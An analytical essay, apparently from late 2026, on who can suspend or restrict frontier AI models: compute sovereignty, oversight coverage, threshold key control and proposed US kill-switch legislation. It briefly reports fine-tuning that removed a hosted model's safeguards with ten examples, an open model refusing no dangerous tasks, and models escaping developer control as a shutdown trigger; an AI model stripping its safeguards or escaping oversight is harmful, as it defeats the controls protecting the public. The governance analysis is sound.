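Most people who download Kimi K3.1 Pro can't run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when engineers compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, the file takes up

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 1.4\ \text{terabytes}.$$

A top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. The practical minimum for running Kimi K3 is a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to the official instructions that Hyperstack cites.

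Cloud companies and chipmakers thus keep a little control over users of the largest open-weight models, though Hyperstack's 32 H100s are only about 4 per cent of the number at which the American rule of November 2026 applies. Smaller models need even less hardware, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that those small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, as listed in its *Open-weight models*. A control on hosting might therefore hold for roughly half a year against someone who can rent a server, and for a year against someone with only a gaming computer.

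Many users won't run the model themselves. Willison notes that Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A company that switches from Claude to Kimi replaces a provider under American authority with one under Chinese authority. To escape both, it has to run the model on its own computers or hire a local firm to do so.

### What governments have built

Governments had begun to invest in their own capacity well before the June shutdown, but they had announced much more capacity than they had working.

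| Programme | Announced | Working or under construction by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion towards four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each (2025) | JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and several smaller machines |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing capacity (2024) | University clusters much smaller than JUPITER |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, with a first target of 10,000 chips (2024) | More than 38,000 chips, which private companies rent out at subsidised rates |
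| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi (2025) | A first 200 megawatts under construction, due in 2026 |

India stands out because it passed its first target, but having chips isn't enough to produce a leading model. In February 2026 Sarvam, a start-up that India's programme supports, unveiled a model with 105 billion parameters. That is less than 4% of Kimi's size, although size is only a rough guide to ability.

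The programmes also depend on the countries they are meant to protect against. JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips. Canada promised the developer Cohere up to C$240 million, to be spent on computing in a Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and its Saudi counterpart Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. National capacity protects a country if someone withdraws a model or closes a cloud account, since delivered chips keep working, but not if the US government refuses the next order.

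The June shutdown can't have caused any of these programmes, and six months is too short to plan, pay for and build a large data centre in response to it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes governments in October as "scrambling to respond" and says many "have yet to make serious moves of any kind".

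Latecomers are also chasing a moving target. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. New capacity is growing about 2.5 times a year. A national cluster that equalled 1 per cent of the world's new capacity when the government ordered it would equal only

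$$\frac{1\%}{2.5^2} = 0.16\%$$

if it opened two years later.

### Managed interdependence, pooling and bargaining

Tanner and colleagues conclude that governments should stop aiming for self-sufficiency. They recommend "managed interdependence," in which a government maps its dependence at each layer of the stack, fixes what it can afford to fix, spreads its purchases among suppliers and partners, and requires products to work together. A health ministry could, for instance, refuse any contract that leaves patient records in a format only one company's model can search. They warn that "sovereign" projects can waste public money, shelter local firms from competition, or help a government control its own citizens.

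A February 2026 Brookings report argues against self-sufficiency in AI and for relying on partners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all donate to Brookings, and all gain if countries keep buying instead of building their own. Brookings says donations don't influence its findings, and the case against self-sufficiency is strong on its own, since no country makes every part of an AI chip. The case for trusting partners is weaker. After the report came out, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues recount, and less than two weeks later Washington told the company to cut off all foreign users.

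Allied democracies could go further by pooling money to build their own frontier models. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimates in a podcast interview that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. At $125 billion a year, that is about 500 times what India planned to spend. The partners would have to agree on who hosts the computers, who gets access first and who can cut off a member's access. The group would face the same temptations as those who control today's systems, but each member would have a vote.

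Leicht has also argued for a cheaper course. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That would make them richer sooner, but also more dependent on whoever supplies the models.

Some countries might bargain instead. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), which argues for national AI strategies, advises countries to find one or two specialist niches in the supply chain, block foreign takeovers of the firms in them, and trade their abilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. A guarantee from a company is less reliable than it looks, because the company can't overrule its own government, as Legion LegalTech found when it lost Fable 5.

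A threat to withhold something the other side needs is more convincing, as China showed with rare earths. But few countries have anything comparable, and those that do can't always use it freely. The Netherlands has ASML, but ASML buys the light source for its most advanced machines from its American subsidiary, which gives the US government leverage over ASML.

Which course makes sense depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe four possible worlds, defined by how fast the frontier moves and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Fast progress and a large gap produce "Chokepoint World", in which a few American companies have systems that nobody can copy, and Washington has both the ability and a reason to ration them. Judging by their names, "Tiered Access" combines slow progress with a large gap, "Transform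 or Die" fast progress with a small gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small gap.

Late 2026 is hard to match to any one of Carnegie's scenarios. Progress is fast, but a gap of three to seven months is large only for users who need the newest abilities, such as people defending networks against the newest attacks. It hardly matters to a hospital that uses AI to read scans. The Carnegie paper finds leverage over the supply chain valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. Chokepoint World would be the easiest scenario to oversee, but also the one in which whoever controls the chokepoints could do the most harm by abusing them.

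### Does restricting access drive users away from oversight?

If people can leave, a restriction may push them to unmonitored systems. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that this can make the world less safe. When a government restricts access and offers no supervised alternative, he expects some users to turn to informal channels, some to grow more dependent on foreign clouds, and some to move to providers outside Western rules. Overseers then see less, even though the danger may be no smaller.

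Gomes offers several kinds of evidence, and they don't all support the claim equally well:

- American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This shows that export controls push some trade underground, but not that the total risk rose.
- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Many people would have used them without any restriction, because they are free and private.
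- In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned public AI tools. This is good evidence that people get around bans. But those tools include hosted services, whose providers can still see what users ask, so it says little about flight to unsupervised systems.

He also points out that further training can remove the safeguards of closed models, a weakness people associate with open ones. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. His remedy is to let weights circulate and have the chips that run them attest to what they are doing, under an international body somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Attestation for that purpose is still a research project.

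AISI points out that a developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up a host's means of stopping misuse. This is the best answer to Gomes, though AISI was not writing about his paper. OpenAI could close the gap the researchers found in its training service, but Z.ai cannot fix a copy of GLM on someone else's server. Refusals built into the model don't make up for this loss of control. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

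The disagreement is partly about numbers. Suppose a provider stops a fraction $s_1$ of dangerous requests, and stricter rules would raise this to $s_2$ but drive away a fraction $m$ of the dangerous users. If nobody stops those who leave, the stricter rules prevent more misuse only if

$$(1-m)\,s_2 > s_1.$$

Raising the rate from 50 to 90 per cent is worthwhile as long as fewer than 44 per cent of the dangerous users leave. No one has measured the share who leave, $m$, and it surely varies among users. An amateur fraudster may give up, while a state's hackers already have several alternatives.

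Gomes seems right about broad restrictions. If a whole country's hospitals and universities are barred from hosted models, the overseer can no longer monitor these mostly harmless users, and they have a reason to improve the alternatives. His argument is much weaker against a narrow refusal, such as blocking help with a pathogen, because a hospital has no reason to leave over it. It is weakest when no open-weight model can yet do the dangerous task, because users who are refused have no alternative to switch to.

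### How much coverage an overseer needs

An overseer's coverage is the share of dangerous attempts that pass through its control point. Coverage can be far below the overseer's market share, since the people it most wants to stop have the most reason to go elsewhere. The amount of coverage needed depends on the kind of harm.

Fraud and ordinary hacking do their damage case by case, so stopping half the attempts prevents roughly half the damage. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that an accidental public release of Mythos in April would have brought more incidents but no sudden catastrophe. After a wave of serious software flaws that October, he largely stood by this, though he admitted he was nervous. If he is right, partial coverage is well worth having for most cybercrime.

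Partial coverage can also be enough when defenders only need more time to fix flaws. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, they will have fixed about 65 per cent after three months and 88 per cent after six. But attackers can use the fixes to develop attacks. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The delay does little to protect a hospital that installs updates late.

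Warning needs less coverage than prevention. An overseer who sees only 30 per cent of requests, chosen at random, still has a

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

chance of seeing at least one of ten requests in the same campaign. A careful attacker won't choose at random, so this works best against people who don't know or don't care that someone is looking.

Training a frontier model is another favourable case, because it takes thousands of chips at once. A private group that evaded checks at a few small cloud companies still couldn't assemble enough chips. A state that can smuggle or build them in bulk could get enough, so partial coverage restrains companies and criminals better than it restrains governments.

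Biological weapons are the hardest case, since a single success could kill an enormous number of people. Say each of several groups has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and an overseer stops every group it covers. The chance that at least one succeeds is then:

| Share of groups covered | 10 groups try | 500 groups try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 5% | 92% |
| 90% | 1% | 39% |

When only a few groups are capable of attempting an attack, partial coverage reduces the risk roughly in proportion. Once an open-weight model makes hundreds of groups capable, even 90 per cent coverage leaves a large risk, and hosting controls can't come close to 90 per cent. The overseer would do better with a control point that users of every model have to pass through. Companies that make DNA to order are one candidate, because someone who designs a virus with a downloaded model still has to get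 the DNA from somewhere.

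## Rules and technical limits on those who hold a control point

Whoever can stop a dangerous AI model can also stop a harmless one. A good design allows justified interventions and prevents unjustified ones, but a measure that helps with one aim can hinder the other. For example, requiring a second signature before an agency suspends a model makes it harder for a corrupt official to punish a company, but also harder for an honest official to stop an attack outside office hours.

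### Splitting a key among several people

Engineers manage this trade-off with threshold control, in which at least $k$ of $n$ key holders must agree before anything happens. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a curve that equals 7 when $x = 0$, such as

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2,$$

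and gives the first person $f(1) = 12$, the second $f(2) = 21$, the third $f(3) = 34$, and so on. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so these three people can work back to the secret: $3 \times 12 - 3 \times 21 + 34 = 7$. Two points fit any number of such curves. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two shares reveal nothing at all.

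Whoever runs the computer that combines the shares could still copy the secret. Threshold signatures avoid this problem because nobody ever assembles the key. Each person produces part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid one.

How many people should have to agree? Say five holders decide independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of acting corruptly when someone proposes an abusive suspension, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a justified one. The chance that an abusive suspension goes through is

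$$\sum_{j=k}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\, 0.9^{\,5-j}.$$

A justified suspension fails if $5-k+1$ holders refuse, which gives the same numbers in reverse order.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that an abusive suspension succeeds | Chance that a justified suspension fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

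These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent, which officials of one government are not. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The president can dismiss both of them, as well as the secretary of homeland security.

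Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a president orders all five holders to approve an abusive suspension and they obey. Even with a three-of-five rule, the risk of abuse rises from 0.9 per cent to

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0086 \approx 5.8\%.$$

A hundred more holders from the same government would not bring it below 5 per cent. Honest holders can also fail together, for instance if they all rely on one laboratory's faulty test. A court, an auditor who answers to the legislature, and an allied government's testing institute would be more independent of each other, provided none of them can put pressure on the company directly, as the United States did with SWIFT in 2018.

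### The ceremony for the internet's root key

Threshold control already protects part of the internet's address book. Since 2010 a digital signature has let computers check that nobody has tampered with the root zone file, which lists the top-level domains. Verisign signs the file with a working key that it changes regularly. ICANN signs each working key with a master key, which it keeps in tamper-resistant devices in two secure buildings, one in California and one in Virginia.

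About every three months, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the buildings:

1. ICANN staff open the safes, and at least three of the site's seven "crypto officers", volunteers from around the world, unlock boxes that contain their smartcards.
2. The cards together activate the device that holds the master key.
3. Everyone checks that the fingerprint of Verisign's request matches the one Verisign sent separately.
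4. The device signs the working keys for the coming quarter, and staff lock everything away again.

ICANN streams the ceremony live and publishes the script and logs. A different group of seven volunteers holds shares of a key that unlocks the backups, and five of them would have to cooperate to use it.

No single insider can secretly use the master key. A ceremony needs only three of a site's seven officers, so five would have to refuse to block one. In February 2020 a safe at the California site jammed, and ICANN held the ceremony four days late. The delay harmed no one because the existing signatures still had weeks left before they expired. When the pandemic kept officers at home that April, some sent their box keys to ICANN, whose staff signed nine months' worth of working keys instead of three months' worth. This was sensible, but for a while the officers' control depended on ICANN's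 staff following the rules.

The officers approve keys but never see the root file, so Verisign could delete .br and still sign the altered file with its working key. Both buildings are also in the United States, where a court could order ICANN to hand over their contents. The ceremony therefore protects well against theft and secret misuse but poorly against the US government. It also follows a fixed schedule, whereas someone deciding whether to suspend an AI model may have only an hour.

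### Chips whose rules need several signatures

James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a similar arrangement for AI chips, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). It uses the same enclosed guarantee processor that could meter a chip's operations. The processor runs software, so its rules can change after the chip leaves the factory, and the designers can require several parties to sign each change.

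Suppose Malaysia buys 50,000 such chips. The United States, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Taiwan and an international agency each hold one key, and the processor accepts new rules only if four of the five have signed them. At first, the only rule is that the chips must report any very large training run. If the United States later wants to add remote shutdown, it has to persuade three others. Malaysia can't block the change alone, so before buying the chips it might insist on a limit in permanent memory that no signature can remove, such as 30 days' notice before any chip stops. The processor would also check version numbers so that nobody could reinstall old rules.

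If Nvidia alone could replace the chip firmware that counts the signatures, the US government could bypass the four-of-five rule by giving Nvidia an order. The rule would therefore have to cover firmware updates too, so even an urgent security fix would need approval from four governments or agencies.

Ansari thinks a single enclosed processor is easier to harden than thousands of small security blocks across the chip, but notes that the chip's security then depends on that one part. The 2026 review also finds that treaties would rely most on the least developed mechanisms, which are metering, proof of training and enforcement in hardware. Gomes, who wants chips like these to make open-weight models safer, acknowledges that older chips without the feature are a problem. Shared control over new chips wouldn't affect anyone who still had enough old ones.

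### What the law can require

Legal limits don't need new hardware, and most of them already exist in other fields.

The first limit is a narrow purpose, because the other limits need a purpose to judge decisions against. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier, writing for the legal site Lawfare, complain that lawmakers have left unclear who could use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill still in outline, would allow the government to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI) objects that such wording sets a standard of judgement without specifying what evidence would meet it. That is a fair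 complaint, but a precise list has gaps. A law that covered only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control couldn't be used against a model that was helping to crash a stock market by lawful trading.

Written reasons should state the dangerous ability, the evidence for it, who supplied that evidence, and why a milder measure wouldn't work. An official can write this in an hour. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger, so the company had little to respond to. The reasons should also be dated. In the Pentagon case, dates let Judge Lin see that the memorandum justifying Anthropic's exclusion came after the announcement.

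Graduated remedies let the holder match the measure to the danger. Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, restricted access and better records for a moderate risk, and temporary restrictions where users can bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. Graduated remedies work only if the provider has already built and tested the finer controls.

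Court review can come before or after the holder acts, and American surveillance law allows both. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve a wiretap on a suspected spy and has seven days to apply to a special court. But that court usually hears only the government's side. It approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. A judge reviewing a model suspension should hear from the provider, or from a lawyer with security clearance who argues against the government.

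An expiry date is a weak limit if whoever issued the order can also renew it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than four decades. If only a judge can extend an order, the official who wants to keep it has more work to do.

Public logs make it harder to hide or rewrite a decision. Websites prove their identity with certificates from private companies, and those companies record new certificates in public logs. Each log's fingerprint depends on every earlier entry, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. In 2015 Google found in the logs that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. An AI agency could publish the fingerprint of a secret order at once and the text a year later. Anyone could then check that officials hadn't changed the text.

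Notifying users lets a hospital switch to its backup and a newspaper find out that someone has cut it off. It also alerts an attacker that investigators are close, so a judge should be able to delay the notice for a short, fixed time.

Compensation makes the public share the cost of a mistake. The US Agriculture Department pays farmers for poultry it orders them to destroy during bird-flu outbreaks, partly so they'll report sick flocks. A fund could pay a model's customers if a court finds that a suspension lacked evidence. But if the money came from the budget of the agency that ordered the suspension, officials might hesitate when they ought to act.

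### Seeing without stopping, and stopping without seeing

A holder that can inspect but not block has to persuade someone else to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI plan that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test each new frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Even so, a published warning could deter customers and insurers, and a mistaken warning would do much less harm than a mistaken suspension.

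A control point holder whose only power is to shut systems down has to rely on information from others. The June 2026 order came close to this situation, since officials acted on a report from Amazon. A holder who depends on such reports can shut down the wrong system even when acting honestly.

It seems better to give the power to inspect and the power to act on the findings to different bodies, so that abuse requires both an inspector who invents or exaggerates evidence and an official who acts on it. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of both would be 0.25 per cent. The drawback is that an inspector who finds a real danger has to convince an official who hasn't seen it.

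### Proposals in Washington

Rasser's proposed agency would have both powers. It would build on CAISI and review new models for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared, it would conduct a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. It would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

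Critics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in 72 hours. Rasser replies that the agency would only check one specific claim against tests it had already run. This is plausible for a jailbreak, but less so for a new ability that the earlier tests didn't cover.

To prevent capture, he wants the agency's leaders to serve fixed, staggered terms and its officials to wait before moving to industry. He also wants published findings, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of companies. Congress's auditors would review the agency, which would close unless Congress renewed it. Fixed terms may protect its leaders less than he hopes. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep several agency members out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although Congress had given them fixed terms.

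Money is another obstacle. According to Rasser, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received around $30 million in total since 2024, whereas policymakers have discussed $100 million a year. An agency that can't afford its own experts will borrow them from the companies it oversees. The White House has reportedly considered a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Lawfare Daily*). That would solve the money problem but make the regulator dependent on industry, which Rasser wants to avoid.

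Anthropic has proposed that a court decide whether the government can suspend an AI model. In June 2026 it asked Congress to let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. A draft bill that it then circulated privately, and that Politico published in October, was much more cautious. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the terms. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

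The main complaint was that these limits would make the power almost useless. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

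Evaluators could also certify themselves, and developers would pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. His objection applies to Rasser's competing evaluators too, unless the agency assigns them or withdraws accreditation from lenient ones. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill from July, would set standards for evaluators and license them.

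*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defending the court's role. Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies but also wanted to prevent abuse of a substantial power. He agreed that the standard for using the power shouldn't be impossible to meet, and promised to revise the draft's limits on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that a dangerous model should be taken down first and argued about afterward.

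Much of this disagreement depends on what waiting costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the danger is real, $D$ the damage done while a court decides, and $C$ the cost of a mistaken suspension over the same period. Acting first is better if

$$p > \frac{C}{C + D}.$$

Suppose a mistaken suspension would cost $50 million. If the danger could do $1 billion of damage, which is the draft's threshold, officials should act first when the probability $p$ that the danger is real is above about 5 per cent. If the danger could do only $10 million of damage, they should wait unless they are more than 83 per cent sure. Mowshowitz is therefore right about catastrophes, though Anthropic has a good point about ordinary jailbreaks.

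Anthropic has reason to fear a government that has already shut down its models and excluded it from military work, but the company's draft might not have helped. Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace export controls. If so, the Commerce Department could avoid the court with another letter like the one in June.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop it | Main limit on the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
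| Rasser's agency | The agency and accredited evaluators | The agency | Deadlines, written findings and court review |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that developers hire | A federal court | The government must prove its case first |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not settled | Homeland Security | Rules that a cybersecurity agency has yet to write |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside reviewers | The federal government | "Due process", with details to follow |

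The AI Kill Switch Act would also fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The cybersecurity agency that would write the rules is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so one department would both define emergencies and respond to them. None of these proposals is law, and any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

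California may move sooner. Bureau of AI reports that the state published recommendations in November 2026 that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that the governor-elect has said he will work on them with the legislature from January. A state and the federal government could then each have the power to shut down the same model. This is the one-of-two case in the threshold table, where either government can act alone, which makes both justified and abusive suspensions easier.

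### Sharing control between countries

International proposals differ in how much power governments would give up, and mutual recognition would require them to give up the least. Rasser wants allied governments to accept each other's security evaluations, starting with the ten members of an existing network of testing bodies and adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The governments would next adopt common test standards and, much later, align their export controls. A developer could then pass one review instead of ten. But each government would keep the power to cut others off, so mutual recognition alone wouldn't have kept British or French users connected in June.

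Shared control would go further. Ansari describes the researcher Haydn Belfield's plan for both an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreement on secure chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The IAEA can detect violations but has little power to stop them. Its inspectors report to a board of governments, which can refer a country to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a response. The board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Council first imposed sanctions 15 months later, in December 2006. Such a process might be fast enough for the construction of a huge data centre, which takes years, but it would be too slow to stop a cyberattack.

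An international body could instead set the rules in advance and let the country where the model runs handle emergencies. That country would have to tell the others within a day, and extending its emergency measures would require an outside vote. It could still act quickly but could no longer cut off its allies for long without their agreement. The United States would have to want such a deal, and it now holds most of the power it would be giving up.

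### One suspension, hour by hour

Suppose a country has adopted these limits. Five reviewers, each appointed by a different body, can suspend a model if three of them agree. One Friday evening, a security company whose owner sells a rival model tells them that a popular hosted model can write working attacks on the equipment that runs water-treatment plants.

| Hour | What happens | Limit at work |
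|---|---|---|
| 0 | The duty officer logs the report, demands the full evidence and records the conflict of interest | Public log |
| 1 | The provider receives the evidence and searches its records | Right to respond |
| 4 | Outside testers get the attack to work in three of ten tries | Independent validation |
| 6 | Three reviewers agree to act; one refuses and one is on an aeroplane | Threshold control |
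| 7 | They order the provider to send all questions about industrial equipment to a weaker model, and give their reasons on one page | Graduated remedies, written reasons |
| 8 | The provider complies and tells its users | Notice |
| 30 | A judge hears both sides and extends the order for a week | Court review |
| 198 | The provider has fixed the flaw, and the order ends | Expiry |

This works well if nobody is using the attack yet. Engineers at water companies get worse answers for about eight days, and everyone else can work as usual. If the judge had found the report false, the order would have ended after 23 hours and a public fund would have paid those engineers' losses.

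Now suppose criminals already have the technique and can disable a plant every two hours. They have hit four by the time the provider complies. Validation took three hours, finding three reviewers took two, and writing the order took one. If the narrow filter fails, the reviewers have to vote again while the attacks continue. The notice to users also warns the criminals, who may hurry or move to another model. If the agency had to finish Rasser's 72-hour review before issuing any order, the criminals could reach 36 plants. Rasser also lists an emergency order as the response to an acute threat, so he may intend something faster. A statute would have to settle whether the review or the order comes first.

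One remedy is to let any single reviewer suspend the model for six hours and require three to agree on anything longer. On the earlier assumptions, one abusive request to all five reviewers would have a 41 per cent chance of causing a six-hour outage, or about 2.5 hours of outage per request on average. An abusive request for a 30-day suspension would have only a 0.9 per cent chance of winning the three votes it needs, but would cause about 6 hours of outage on average because the suspension is much longer. If one reviewer could impose the full 30 days, the average would be about 295 hours.

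A six-hour pause could still disrupt an election night, and a corrupt reviewer could try to impose one pause after another. The law could allow each reviewer one pause per model per year, protect hospitals' access to a weaker model, and make every pause public within a day. Imposing a pause could easily take an hour, because someone has to answer the phone, read the evidence and reach the provider. The provider can block the requests within minutes without anyone's permission, so the water plants depend mostly on the provider's own staff for that first hour.
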